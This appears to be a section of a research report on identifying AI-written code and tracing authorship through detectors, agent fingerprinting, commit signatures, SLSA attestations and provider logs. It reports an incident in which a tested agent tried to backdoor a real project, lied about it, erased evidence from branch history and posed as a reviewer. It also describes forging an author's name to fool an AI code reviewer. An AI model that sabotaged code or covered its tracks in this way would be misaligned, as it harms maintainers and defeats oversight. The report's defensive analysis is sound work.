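Much of what distinguishes model families is outside the program logic. Kupfer, Hader and colleagues (2026) found in *WWTC@UniA at SemEval-2026 Task 13* that comments and other ordinary language inside the code were valuable for identifying which family had written it. But comments are also the easiest part to delete. Commit messages and pull request descriptions contain more ordinary language, so they may make an agent easier to identify.

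### The SemEval competition

SemEval is an annual competition in which research teams build systems for the same language-processing tasks. Its 2026 code task, ACL's *SemEval-2026 Task 13*, tests whether a system trained on code from programming contests can recognise AI-written code in GitHub repositories. As in AICD Bench, the teams trained their systems on 500,000 contest samples, 91% of them in Python, and the systems were then tested on new languages and domains.

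Subhiksha G, Sanjai M and colleagues (2026), in *Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, fine-tuned CodeBERT, an older encoder for code, to detect AI-written code. Its F1 score was 0.99 on the training data but 0.35 on the test data. It caught 88% of the AI-written code in the test, but only 22% of the samples it flagged were AI-written. If about 22% of all the test samples were AI-written, as in AICD Bench, flagging samples at random would have been just as precise.

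Bigger models' scores fell less between familiar code and the test. *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken, 2026) describes training language models to say whether code was machine-generated by answering with a single token, 0 or 1. The training was deliberately light, with one pass through the data, small adjustments, and most of the Python samples discarded so that each language counted equally. The eight-billion-parameter model scored 0.991 on familiar code and 0.450 on the test, while the 72-billion-parameter model scored 0.996 and 0.789. Someone choosing between them by their scores on familiar code would have seen almost no difference.

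Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026), in *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, raised a detector's score by changing only the cut-off. Their fine-tuned version of Gemma 3 scored 0.480 when they flagged every sample with a probability of AI authorship above 50%, and 0.698 when they flagged only the samples for which the model reported a probability of 100%. The model ranked the samples fairly well, but the 50% cut-off flagged far too many of them as AI-written.

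*FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller detector, a two-level decision tree that uses only the share of lines that are comments and the share of words in those comments that are verbs. It scored 0.656, and adding a couple of hand-written rules raised that to 0.674. In an early trial on 1,000 test samples, a detector built on the encoder GraphCodeBERT fell from 0.982 to 0.251.

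One of those rules shows how a benchmark can make a detector look better than it is. In about 5,000 of the 500,000 training samples, the name of the programming language stood alone on a line before the code, as when a chatbot labels a code block. Flagging those samples added 0.05 to the score of a detector that called everything else human. A Python file that began with the bare word `python` would crash, so this clue would almost never appear in committed code. Chauhan and Nur classed about a third of the test samples as a mix of code and prose, and most prose outside comments would also break a program.

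The table shows macro F1 for classifying code as human- or machine-written. Ispas and Nisioi (2026) came sixth of 81 teams with the detector they describe in *Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13*.

| System | Macro F1 on the test |
|---|---|
| Berdichevsky and colleagues, 72 billion parameters | 0.789 |
| Ispas and Nisioi | 0.737 |
| Berdichevsky and colleagues, official entry | 0.730 |
| Skurla and colleagues | 0.698 |
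| Yotkova and colleagues | 0.674 |
| Organisers' CodeBERT baseline | 0.305 |

Chauhan and Nur report a higher figure, 0.845, but give no official rank. Their rates for the two classes also imply an accuracy of about 85%, not the 89% they report.

Results on the other SemEval tasks were much as we would expect from AICD Bench. In the task of naming the model family, Ispas and Nisioi scored 0.422 and came seventh of 34. In the task of sorting code into human, AI, mixed and disguised, Skurla and colleagues scored 0.686 and came fifth of 32.

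### Why the two sets of scores differ

The best SemEval systems scored well above random guessing, but no trained detector in AICD Bench did. This difference does not come from the tests, which the same group of researchers built with the same training languages and the same eight test languages. CodeBERT also scored about the same on each (28.64 out of 100 in AICD Bench and 30.5 in SemEval).

The results differ because the SemEval teams put more effort into their detectors. For AICD Bench, Orel and colleagues trained standard encoders with a standard recipe, using three passes through the data, and wrote that they were not aiming for the best possible results. The SemEval teams used models up to hundreds of times larger, stopped training early and adjusted their cut-offs. A real signal does carry over to unfamiliar code, but detectors trained in the usual way miss it.

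But the teams also had help that a company checking its own code would lack. The organisers let Skurla and colleagues use a sample from the test to choose among versions of their model. Yotkova and colleagues could submit a trivial system, add one rule and see how the score changed. To set a cut-off for a new repository in the same way, someone would need a few hundred changes from it whose authorship is known for certain. A project with reliable provenance records could supply them, but such a project has the least need for a detector.

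Two detectors with the same F1 of 0.789 can also make different kinds of mistakes. If 22% of the test code was AI-written, a detector that caught 80% of it and wrongly flagged 15% of human code would get that score, and so would one that caught 60% and wrongly flagged 6%. About 60% of the changes flagged by the first detector would be AI-written, compared with about 74% for the second. A project might reasonably want either, depending on how many wrong flags its reviewers can handle.

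### Code from newer models and real agents

None of these tests covers the coding models of late 2026. The newest models in AICD Bench date from mid-2025, and its only OpenAI models are GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. It includes no Claude models, though Claude Code was among the agents with the most labelled commits in the 2025 census. Droid, which the SemEval data builds on, includes neither Claude nor any reasoning model because their output would have cost too much.

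These results don't show whether newer models are harder to detect. Better models might write more like experienced engineers, or they might share a polished style that is easy to recognize. Either way, detectors trained on older models probably won't work well on newer ones. In AICD Bench, the average score for identifying a model's family fell from 0.149 to 0.046 when the detector hadn't seen that particular model before, even though it had seen other models from the same family.

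The samples also differ from the code an agent usually writes. Droid and AICD Bench kept only code of 6 to 300 lines that parsed correctly, which excludes the smallest fixes. Most samples are self-contained, whereas an agent usually edits an existing file and often copies its style. Length alone may matter less than expected. When Chauhan and Nur cut their detector's input from 512 tokens to 64, its macro F1 fell only from 99.3 to 94.6, but they tested it on contest code similar to its training data. Nobody has shown that 64 tokens are enough to classify an edit inside a file someone else wrote.

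Reliable human-written samples are also getting harder to find. Some of the code labelled human-written in Droid dates from after coding assistants became popular, so a few samples may be mislabelled AI code. The researchers removed the 7% of samples that an earlier detector classified with the least confidence. Code that is certainly human-written gets older every year, and its libraries and habits become dated, so a detector may learn to recognise the code's age instead of who wrote it.

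### Counting AI-written code without judging each change

Detectors have nevertheless produced some of the best-known figures on AI coding. Daniotti and colleagues (*Science*, 2026) estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States by the end of 2024. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) also applied detection to code from public projects. Such estimates can be sound even when many individual classifications are wrong, because researchers who know a detector's error rates can correct the total.

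Let d be the detection rate, f the false alarm rate and q the share of functions that the detector flags. The AI-written share p is then

p = (q − f) / (d − f)

Suppose a detector flags 80% of AI-written functions and 10% of human-written ones, and AI wrote 290 of the 1,000 functions it checks. It flags 232 of the AI-written functions and 71 of the 710 human-written ones, or 303 in total. Subtracting the false alarm rate from the share flagged and dividing by the difference between the two rates, (0.303 − 0.10) / 0.70, gives the correct AI-written share of 29%. But 71 of the 303 flags are wrong, and the detector misses 58 AI-written functions. Checking 100,000 functions instead of 1,000 would make the estimate accurate to within about 0.4 percentage points, but it would not make the verdict on any one function more reliable.

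The method depends on knowing the detection rate and the false alarm rate, and a larger sample cannot correct a mistake in either. If the false alarm rate were really 15%, the same calculation would give 34%. If new models had lowered the detection rate to 60% without anyone noticing, it would give 21%. Researchers can check the false alarm rate on code written before coding assistants existed, where every flag is a false alarm. If they are studying one language on one site, they can also train the detector on the kind of code they will measure, to avoid most of the collapse seen in AICD Bench.

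Comparisons within a project need more care. Detectors tend to flag human-written boilerplate as AI-written, so a survey that finds AI code concentrated in boilerplate may partly reflect false alarms. Estimates of change over time are safer if the error rates stay constant, because a constant number of false alarms cancels out when one year's figure is subtracted from the next.

A reviewer with a single pull request has no total to subtract from. In the example, a flag raises the chance that AI wrote the function from 29% to about 77%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 8%. That could help the reviewer decide which unlabelled changes to read first. But those odds are for a function drawn at random from everything the detector saw, so the reviewer can't rely on them for a change that someone has disguised.

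## Can an agent be recognised by how it describes its changes?

Writers have more freedom in commit messages and pull request descriptions than in code, so an agent's habits may be recognisable there even when its code is not.

In January 2026, Ghaleb's *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* tested whether a classifier could identify which agent made a pull request, using 33,580 pull requests by Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Ghaleb took 53 measurements of each pull request, such as the length of its commit messages, the number of bullet points in its description and the hour of submission, then dropped 12 that largely duplicated others. Ghaleb used the remaining 41 to train XGBoost, a classifier that combines many small decision trees. It achieved an F1 score of 97.2% on pull requests held back from training.

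The study's overall F1 is weighted by each agent's share of the pull requests, and Codex wrote 64.9% of them. The F1 was 0.99 for Codex but only 0.67 for Claude Code, because the classifier missed 43% of Claude Code's pull requests and labelled most of those as Devin's. The macro F1, which weights all agents equally, was about 0.89. The study included no human-written pull requests, so it couldn't show whether the classifier can tell an agent from a person.

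### Where the labels come from

The pull requests came from AIDev, a collection in which the pattern of agent use is very different from that in commit records. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a curated subset of 33,596 pull requests, all from projects with more than 100 stars, and Ghaleb used nearly all of these. The newest pull request is from 30 July 2025, according to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026).

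Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests from the developer's own account, so the account name doesn't identify them. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, therefore searched for each agent differently. They identified Devin by its own account, and Codex, Copilot and Cursor by branch names that begin with the agent's name, such as "codex/". For Claude Code, they searched for the text "Co-Authored-By: Claude".

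Labels based on such traces are rarely wrong about an agent's involvement. Robbes and colleagues found one false match when they checked 398 pull requests from their own search for agent traces. But the Claude Code label makes the test circular. The study collected Claude Code pull requests by searching for the co-author line, so every one of them contains it. A classifier that can see the line can recognise them without learning anything about how Claude Code writes.

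### How a trailer can pass for a style

Leftover trailers can also inflate a score by changing a message's line count. If an agent writes the one-line message "Fix login redirect" and its software adds a trailer underneath, a program that counts multi-line messages will include this one and treat the added lines as the agent's writing habit.

In *AgenTag* (2026), a follow-up study from August, Ghaleb found that the effect is large. Removing the trailers reduced the average share of commit messages with more than one line from 84% to 28% in Devin's pull requests, and from 55% to 2% in Copilot's. This share was the most important of the 41 measurements in the first study, which had left the trailers in.

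The first study also described some of the habits it found incorrectly. It reported that Codex wrote long, multi-line commit messages and that Cursor used many bullet points. In the follow-up, Codex wrote the shortest messages and Cursor used the fewest bullets. The first study had relied on importance scores, which show that a measurement separates an agent from the others but not whether the agent's value is high or low.

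Still, most of the original result remained when Ghaleb removed the leftover text. Running XGBoost on a similar set of 41 measurements then gave a weighted F1 of 0.954.

### How AgenTag works

AgenTag takes four inputs from each pull request: the title and description, the commit messages, the added lines of code, and the 41 measurements of behaviour. Before it measures anything, it removes text in which an agent identifies itself, in three tiers:

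1. It deletes trailers and similar lines, such as "Co-authored-by" and "Generated with".
2. It deletes links to the agent's website and the vendor's template text, such as the heading "Link to Devin run".
3. It deletes any agent's name that remains in a sentence but keeps the rest of the sentence. This also removes the word "cursor" from sentences about databases, where it is an ordinary technical term.

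Existing language models turn the text and code into lists of numbers. A small neural network then reduces the combined inputs to 128 numbers, which serve as the pull request's coordinates. Ghaleb trained the network to place pull requests by the same agent close together and those by different agents far apart. AgenTag averages the positions of each agent's training examples and assigns a new pull request to the agent whose average is nearest.

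The map named the agent with a weighted F1 of 0.957 and a macro F1 of 0.840. XGBoost did about as well, with a slightly lower weighted F1 and a slightly higher macro F1 of 0.854. Unlike XGBoost, the map can also handle agents it was not trained on. A pull request far from every known agent's centre may come from an unknown agent, and ten labelled examples are enough to add a rough centre for a new one.

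### Agents differ more in their messages than in their code

AgenTag can also separate AI-written pull requests from human-written ones. The table shows its F1 on each task with different inputs. To test whether it could identify the agent, Ghaleb used 2,500 pull requests from each agent, except Cursor and Claude Code, which had fewer, so all of their pull requests were included. The test for separating AI from human pull requests used equal numbers of each.

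| Input | Which agent? | AI or human? |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Title and description | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Description and commit messages | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Combined inputs | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Guessing would score about 0.5 on the second task, so the code alone helps only a little. Adding code to the other inputs did not improve results on the first task. Code seems more useful for identifying human programmers, since earlier researchers could pick out contest programmers by their code.

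The agents have distinctive habits. Copilot, for example, opens 97% of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan". Claude Code tends to write a summary line followed by bulleted details, and its typical commit message is 231 characters long, excluding the trailer. Among the other four agents, the longest typical message is 58 characters, and Codex's is 35.

Ghaleb concludes that the code is inherently less distinctive than the descriptions. That may be too strong, because AgenTag reads only the first 4,000 characters of added code, and Ghaleb did not train the code-reading models for the task. Detectors trained on code scored far higher than 0.65 when the test code resembled their training data. It is safer to conclude that descriptions give a usable signal with less work, since a project can check the description as soon as someone opens a pull request, without downloading the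 code.

### What is left without the signatures

To find out how much the agents' self-identifying text helped, Ghaleb ran AgenTag on descriptions and commit messages with all three tiers of that text removed, and again with it restored.

| Agent | F1 with signatures removed | F1 with signatures restored |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.983 | 0.992 |
| Copilot | 0.971 | 0.985 |
| Devin | 0.878 | 0.945 |
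| Cursor | 0.739 | 0.832 |
| Claude Code | 0.446 | 0.717 |

Removing the signatures hardly affects how well AgenTag identifies Codex and Copilot, but it makes Claude Code much harder to identify. Removing the trailers alone causes most of Claude Code's drop in score. AgenTag also had few examples of Claude Code's style to learn from, because the data included only 458 of its pull requests. Adding the behavioural measurements raises Claude Code's score without signatures to 0.556, which is still poor.

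A company that relied on AgenTag to find unlabelled Claude Code changes should therefore expect something like the lower score. The higher score applies only when the label is still there, in which case a simple text search would be enough to find the changes.

### New projects and unknown agents

The human-written pull requests in AIDev come from more popular projects than the AI-written ones, so a detector could have learned to recognise the projects instead of the authors. Ghaleb's strictest check used only the 810 projects that had both kinds of pull request, and tested the detector on projects it had not seen in training. From descriptions alone, the detector scored 0.81, down from 0.85. It kept most of its performance, though some of that may reflect the work people choose to give to agents.

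Ghaleb tested whether AgenTag can detect unknown agents by leaving each of the five agents out of the training data in turn. The average AUC (the same measure as the AUROC used for watermarks) was 0.84. This means that, given a random pull request from the unknown agent and one from a known agent, AgenTag wrongly rates the known agent's as less familiar about one time in six. Devin and Cursor were easier to detect and raise the average. The other three agents scored about 0.80 to 0.82.

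AgenTag's text-only version also did worse on pull requests newer than its training data. Its macro F1 fell from 0.805 to 0.749 when Ghaleb trained it on the earliest 70% of the pull requests and tested it on the rest. This drop occurred within a dataset that covers only seven months and ends in July 2025. The agents have since changed models and templates, so accuracy today could be quite different.

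### "Human" pull requests that disclose AI help

Ghaleb found that 334 of the 6,618 pull requests (5.0%) in AIDev's human-written set contain explicit signs of AI help, such as a "Generated with" line. The true share that had AI help is probably higher.

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) inspected suspicious pull requests in the human set by hand and removed 1,044, nearly 16% of the set. That count includes pull requests from ordinary bots that don't use a language model.

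If 5% of the examples labelled human are really AI-written, a perfect detector would score only about 0.975 on a balanced test, because some of its correct answers would be counted as mistakes. That is still well above AgenTag's 0.89, so labelling errors on this scale can't explain most of its shortfall. The mislabelled examples also train the detector to classify some AI-written text as human.

AgenTag can help find pull requests wrongly labelled as human. It gave 87 of the "human" pull requests more than a 90% chance of being AI-written, and 39.1% of those disclosed AI help. AgenTag removes such disclosures before it makes its estimate, so this suggests that it picks up real signs of AI writing. We don't know whether the other pull requests were AI-written.

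### Is it style, or just length?

A larger and newer study, *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. It looked at single commits instead of whole pull requests, with agent data from June 2025 to August 2026, and included Google's agent Jules but not Codex. The study hid the agents' signatures and then tested detectors on 2.7 million commits, 5.9% of which came from a known agent.

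The researchers' best detectors reached an AUC of 0.859. One of these used only the words in the commit message, and adding the code did not improve it. But at the cut-off the researchers set, only about a third of flagged commits were known to be AI-written. Some of the others were probably unlabelled AI commits, so the true precision may be higher. GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model not trained for the task, did about as well on a smaller sample as the simpler trained detectors.

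Much of the signal was length. In a typical project, the median Claude Code message had 73 words and the median human message had 10. A detector that used only the numbers of message words, changed lines and changed files had an AUC of 0.789, almost the same as the 0.792 of the researchers' main detector, which used 32 measurements. When the researchers compared each agent commit with human commits of similar size from the same project, programming language and month, the main detector's AUC for Claude Code fell from 0.786 to 0.543, barely better than guessing.

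This doesn't mean that AgenTag measures only length. A pull request contains more text than a single commit. When Ghaleb left out the text-length measurements and the most obvious formatting habits, a classifier still identified the agent with a weighted F1 of 0.762. But Ghaleb did not compare AI-written and human-written pull requests of the same length, so nobody knows how much of the 0.89 depends on length.

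The two studies also disagree about what counts as a signature. Ghaleb treats "Initial plan" as a habit and leaves it in, while Horikawa and colleagues regard it as a leftover signature because Copilot's standard workflow produces it. In their comparison of similar-sized commits, keeping the "Initial plan" lines and the co-author trailers raised the AUC for Copilot from 0.737 to 0.907. An auditor can reasonably use any clue that works, but one that depends on a single vendor's workflow can disappear suddenly if the vendor changes that workflow.

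In 2026, the share of Copilot's commit messages containing an "Initial plan" line fell from 26.3% in February to 8.8% in April, then recovered. (These figures are lower than Ghaleb's 97% because they count every commit in a project's main history, not just the first commit in each pull request.) A detector trained in June 2025 and left unchanged had an AUC of 0.83 for Copilot that July, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August.

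New agents were a problem here as well. When Horikawa and colleagues left Claude Code out of the training data, the main detector's AUC for Claude Code's commits was 0.702. The detector caught 0.5% of those commits at the cut-off that had worked best for the other agents.

### What a match is worth in a search for sabotage

None of the agents in these tests had a reason to hide. The message is also the easiest part of a change to rewrite, because a new message can't break the program. A developer could replace Claude Code's 73 words with ten, or an agent could write only ten itself. Ghaleb points out that a line in a project's instruction file asking for a plain, human-like style might lower accuracy, but did not test this. Anthropic's undercover mode already gives Claude Code a similar instruction.

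A match also doesn't show that the code is safe. For the log scanner described earlier, "Skip very long lines to speed up scanning" would be a true description in the agent's usual style, whatever the agent's motive for the change.

Comparing the description with the code can catch cruder deception. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) scored 23,247 agent pull requests for mismatches and found serious ones in 1.7%. They also classified 432 pull requests that people had judged partly or wholly inconsistent. In 45.4% of these, the description claimed changes that the agent had not made, and in 22.0% it left out significant changes. Omissions matter more for sabotage, but the score relies on rough signs, such as whether a description is too short for the amount of code, so a well-described feature with one hidden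 flaw would pass.

Investigators might be able to identify the agent from a match, but not the model it was running. Copilot and Cursor both let users choose among models from several companies, and a habit like writing "Initial plan" comes from the agent's workflow. If one model had been planting flaws, investigators would still need the session records to find its other changes.

Ghaleb writes that AgenTag's ability to spot unknown agents "supports triage rather than adjudication", meaning that a project can use a flag to decide what to review, but not who wrote it. Horikawa and colleagues take the same view of commits. But in their data, reviewers who read the 1% of commits that the main detector ranked most likely to be AI-written would see only 5.3% of the known agent commits.

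## Which evidence could a hiding author not change?

Authors can change anything they write themselves, including the code, the commit message and the trailer that credits an AI. They have less control over records that other people or machines make, such as a hosting site's list of who uploaded what. An investigator can therefore put more trust in evidence that the author neither made nor could change afterwards.

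### Four kinds of author

Suppose Maya submits the change that makes the log scanner skip very long lines, and an agent on her laptop wrote it. She might be cooperative, with every recording tool switched on. She might be careless and never have thought about labels. She might be hiding her use of AI, perhaps because the project bans it. Or the agent might have planted the flaw on purpose and, without Maya's knowledge, be trying to pass the change off as her work. AI developers take this last possibility seriously. Anthropic's risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview lists code backdoors (hidden ways into a program) that would help future misaligned models.

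| Evidence | Maya cooperates | Maya is careless | Maya hides AI use | The agent hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trailer | Agent adds it | Often missing | Maya deletes it | Agent leaves it out |
| Line-level log | Hooks write it | Has gaps | Maya can edit it | Agent can edit it |
| Commit message | Honest | Honest, perhaps vague | Maya rewrites it | Agent can imitate Maya |
| Code | Agent's usual style | Agent's usual style | Maya can disguise it | Agent can disguise it |
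| Commit signature | Maya's key | Usually none | Maya's key | Maya's key, if the agent can use it |
| Hosting site's upload record | Maya's account | Maya's account | Maya's account | Maya's account |
| Model provider's log | Provider writes it | Provider writes it | Provider writes it, unless Maya runs a model herself | Provider writes it |

If Maya is careless, the existing records are probably true, but a missing record means little. *The Attribution Problem* (kody-w, 2026) describes an ordinary case. Git credited kody-w with 338 lines that Claude Code had written, and only the pull request mentioned the agent.

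When Maya or the agent is hiding something, the trailer, the line-level log and the message are very weak evidence. The code is only slightly better, because rewriting it defeats most watermarks and detectors miss some disguised code. The hosting site's record is harder to change because people have to log in to upload commits, but it shows only whose account uploaded them. Of the evidence in the table, only the provider's log would reliably show that a model wrote the change.

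A hiding agent that runs on a provider's servers can't easily move itself elsewhere to avoid the provider's log, whereas Maya can choose a model that runs on her own computer and leaves no such log. When the agent is the one hiding, investigators can also ask Maya whether she wrote the code. They should ask soon, since few developers remember every line they committed a year ago.

### Credit to a trusted person

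Because Git doesn't check the author's name, a hiding author can also use someone else's. *GitHub Commit Autopsy*, by ramimac, examines a commit that carried the name of the chief executive of Vercel, a web hosting company. The commit's message imitated a real bug fix and included a fake reference to a pull request. A forger can choose the date as well. Nobody can forge the hash, but a correct hash doesn't show that the commit belongs in the project.

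GitHub can make a forged author name more convincing because it links each commit to the account that has registered the author's email address. A forged commit can therefore link to a trusted developer's real profile. Holtgrave, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Open-Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult*, examined about 50,000 critical open-source projects and found contribution workflows open to this kind of abuse in 85.9% of them. They also found 573,043 email addresses in old commits that a stranger could claim, and GitHub would then credit those commits to the stranger's account.

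According to SC Media, the company Manifold Security forged a developer's name in April 2026 to get malicious code past an AI reviewer built on Claude, in a workflow that automatically approved requests from "recognized industry legends". A rule like that would be unsafe even if nobody could forge a name, because it would approve a genuine commit from the trusted developer's laptop, including one that an agent had written there.

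A person can also plant a flaw by hand and falsely credit a model in a commit trailer. Investigators might then spend weeks searching that model's other work while the person goes unnoticed. The provider's log would help because it would contain no session that produced the code.

### What a commit signature proves

Git has a built-in defence against borrowed names, which is to sign commits. It works like this:

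1. The developer creates two linked keys, a private one to keep secret and a public one to share.
2. When the developer commits, Git gathers the state of the files, the message, and the names of the author and committer. A signing program computes a hash of all this and signs it with the private key.
3. Anyone with the public key can check the signature. The check fails if someone has since altered the code, the message or a trailer.
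4. The reader still has to know whose public key it is. GitHub and GitLab handle this by letting users add public keys to their accounts.

A valid signature proves that someone with access to the private key signed exactly this content. If a stranger put Maya's name on a commit, the commit would lack her signature. But a signature doesn't show that Maya wrote or read the code, or that the code is sound. If her laptop signs every commit automatically, it will sign the agent's commits too.

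Special hardware can stop an agent from copying Maya's private key, but the agent may still be able to ask the hardware for a signature. Requiring Maya to touch a device for each signature would prevent that, at least until she started tapping out of habit without checking what she was approving. It would be better to give the agent its own key and no access to hers. Its commits would then carry a signature that identifies the agent, and it couldn't sign as Maya.

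Stolen keys are a practical risk with agents. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, an agent obtained a signing key and issued its own valid identity tokens, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

Holtgrave and colleagues found that 95.4% of users had never signed a commit. They also found that 72.1% of projects had no signed commits, and only 0.2% had signatures on every commit. About half of the commits from 2023 were signed, presumably because a small number of busy contributors sign theirs. In most projects, then, an unsigned commit is no reason for suspicion, so a forger can leave the signature out. Signatures protect a project against commits made under someone else's name only if the project refuses unsigned commits.

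### Signed statements about a change

A commit signature doesn't say what the signer meant by it. Maya might have signed because she wrote the code, because she reviewed it, or because her laptop signs everything. An attestation makes the claim explicit. The usual model comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry standard for showing where software came from. SLSA's *Software attestations* divides an attestation into layers, which might look like this for the log scanner:

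- The subject identifies what the claim is about, here the hash of the commit.
- The predicate is the claim itself, such as "version 3 of this model wrote the change in session 881".
- The statement joins the subject to the predicate.
- The envelope holds the statement and the signature of whoever makes the claim, here the service that runs the agent.

To check a signed claim about a commit, an investigator computes the commit's hash, compares it with the hash in the claim's subject, and verifies the signature. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, the format SLSA recommends for this layer, only the hash determines whether a claim applies, and file names are only a convenience. That makes it hard to move a true claim onto different code. But squashing commits produces a new hash, which breaks the match, as it does for Agent Trace records, unless someone issues a new claim.

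The signature shows only who made the claim, so a service could sign a false one. A careful design therefore keeps the signing key away from whatever the claim describes. One way to do this is with a workload identity, which a platform gives to a running program instead of a person. *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, a talk on how the code-hosting company GitLab signs its build records, sets out the steps:

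1. GitLab checks that the project and the job (an automated task such as building the program) are eligible.
2. After the job ends, GitLab's own backend writes the record, including the source, the commit and details of the machine that ran the job.
3. The backend presents its identity to a certificate service, which returns a certificate that lasts about 10 minutes. The certificate ties a temporary key to that identity.
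4. The backend signs the record, and a public log called Rekor stores the signature. Entries can be added to Rekor but not quietly removed.
5. GitLab keeps the signed record for two years, and users can check the certificate, the log entry and the identity.

The job can't sign anything, so an agent that took it over couldn't sign a false account of its actions. The temporary key also soon becomes useless to a thief. The two-year limit could hinder tracing, since sabotage might go unnoticed for longer.

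SLSA's *Source* applies the same idea to changes in a repository. From its second level up, the hosting platform must issue a record whenever a protected branch changes, showing when it changed, who changed it and which rules were in force. The fourth and highest level requires two trusted people to agree to every change. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, but the platform can only identify accounts. If an agent uploads a change through Maya's account and one colleague approves it, the platform counts two people, even though the colleague may be the only person who has read the code.

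The standard also lets each platform choose the format of these source records, so the records don't have to mention AI. Attested Delivery's *ADR 0005* (2026), one project's design decision from June, tries to add this information by copying commit trailer fields, such as the AI tool and session, into the signed build record. When an agent commits from an automated GitHub workflow, a short-lived certificate supports this AI label. For code from a laptop, the signed record only copies what was in the trailer. Signing protects the label from later changes but can't correct a label that was already false.

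These records also do not show that code is safe. SLSA does not cover whether developers followed secure coding practices, or whether the organisation that produced the software is malicious. Its *Build* track guards against tampering during and after the step that turns source code into a finished program. With all of this in place, Maya's users could be sure that the log scanner they were running matched the code in the repository, but it would still have the flaw.

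### A proposal for labelling AI help

*Identity-Attributed Git Commits via Tier-Structured Trailers* (Morrison, 2026) proposes a standard way to name people, automated agents and AI models in signed commits. Morrison published it in August 2026 as an Internet-Draft, a working document of the group that develops internet standards. It is not a standard, and it expires in February 2027 unless someone renews or replaces it.

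The proposal has three main trailers. "Acted-By" names the person or organisation responsible for the commit, "Executed-By" names an automated agent working under delegated authority, and "Drafted-With" names an AI model. People and agents can hold keys, and readers would look up a person's public key through the domain name system. Models hold no keys, so nothing verifies the "Drafted-With" line.

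Morrison calls the result of signing "recognition-grade rather than certainty-grade", meaning that the signature helps establish who is answerable for a commit but not what happened when someone made it. The signature doesn't show that the signer wrote or reviewed the code, that any named tool took part, or that an agent stayed within its authority. Software that checks these commits must not treat a missing AI label as evidence that no AI was involved.

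The design has two weaknesses. The signature covers only the tree hash, a number computed from all the project's files at that commit, and it usually stops matching after a rebase. Morrison chose the tree hash so that signatures would survive when Git replaces a commit, as in a rebase, but a rebase usually brings in other people's edits, which change the hash.

Maya's signature also doesn't cover the commit message, so someone could delete or add a "Drafted-With" line after she had signed, and the signature would still be valid. Morrison argues that a false line would at least be attributable to the signer, but that doesn't follow if somebody else could have added it. Git's own signatures do cover the message, and a commit can carry both kinds. An optional extra trailer would tie the signature to a specific commit through a public log, but no document defines that log yet.

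### An agent that rewrote its own history

In July 2026, an agent tried to change the record of its own work without being told to. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well models could break into simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how the agent, running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The project had no connection to the test, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), and the pull request included a working bug fix as cover.

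A student, Sinan Can Demir, warned the project's maintainer that an AI agent's code was malicious, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The agent denied it and replaced the branch's history with a version that left out the evidence. It then posed as a user of the software, through a second account, and claimed to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. The maintainer closed the pull request anyway.

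SLSA's rule against replacing history might not have prevented this, because it applies to protected branches, such as a project's main one, and the agent rewrote the branch for its own pull request. To keep that evidence, a hosting site would have to save every version of a pull request.

The agent altered some of the evidence, but it could not reach AISI's records, and these exposed it. The institute's network monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and staff then used the transcripts of the test runs to reconstruct what had happened. They could also see that the agent had considered taking on a new identity and continuing.

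This is one chain of behaviour in an unusual test. AISI had switched off the companies' safeguards against cyber misuse and given the agents open internet access, and it isn't sure how far the agent believed its targets were real. AISI said this was the first time it had seen such risks appear so clearly without specific prompting, so there is little basis for judging how often a coding agent would do the same in ordinary work. The transcripts survived, but the agents never tried to attack AISI's own systems, so the test doesn't show whether an agent that tried to delete the transcripts would have succeeded.

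### Logs kept by the model's provider

The provider is well placed to keep a record because everything a model writes is on the provider's servers before it reaches anyone's laptop. If the provider stores each response before sending it, the response is recorded before the agent can act on it. An agent with full control of Maya's laptop could alter her commits, her Git notes and her copy of the conversation, but it would have no access to the provider's copy.

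Storing the log in append-only form protects it further. In a simple version, each entry includes a hash of the one before it. Changing an old entry changes every later hash, so anyone who has kept a recent hash can detect the change. This also protects the provider's customers, since the provider couldn't remove an embarrassing session unnoticed. However, the hashes can't be used to find a session that the provider never logged.

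An investigator would search the log for code that the project had merged. A provider can search its transcripts on a large scale. After four incidents in which Claude reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic scanned a large set of stored transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Matching code would be a different task, and a model's review of its own transcripts is less reassuring when that model is the suspect.

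The log contains code that the agent read as well as code that it wrote, so a match alone doesn't show that the agent wrote the code. Maya's own functions, for example, will appear in the log whenever the agent opens her files. A match is evidence of authorship only if the model produced the text and it wasn't already in the project. Short or common lines prove nothing, because thousands of sessions will contain `return None`. A long, distinctive passage is much better evidence, but a small fix may not contain one.

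Storing the sessions is probably a smaller problem than keeping them private. If 1,000 developers each run 20 sessions a day, and each session takes up two megabytes, that adds 40 gigabytes a day, or about 10 terabytes in a working year, which a software company can easily afford. But the sessions contain unreleased code, customers' data and sometimes passwords, so a store of all of them would attract thieves. Some customers therefore have agreements under which the provider keeps nothing.

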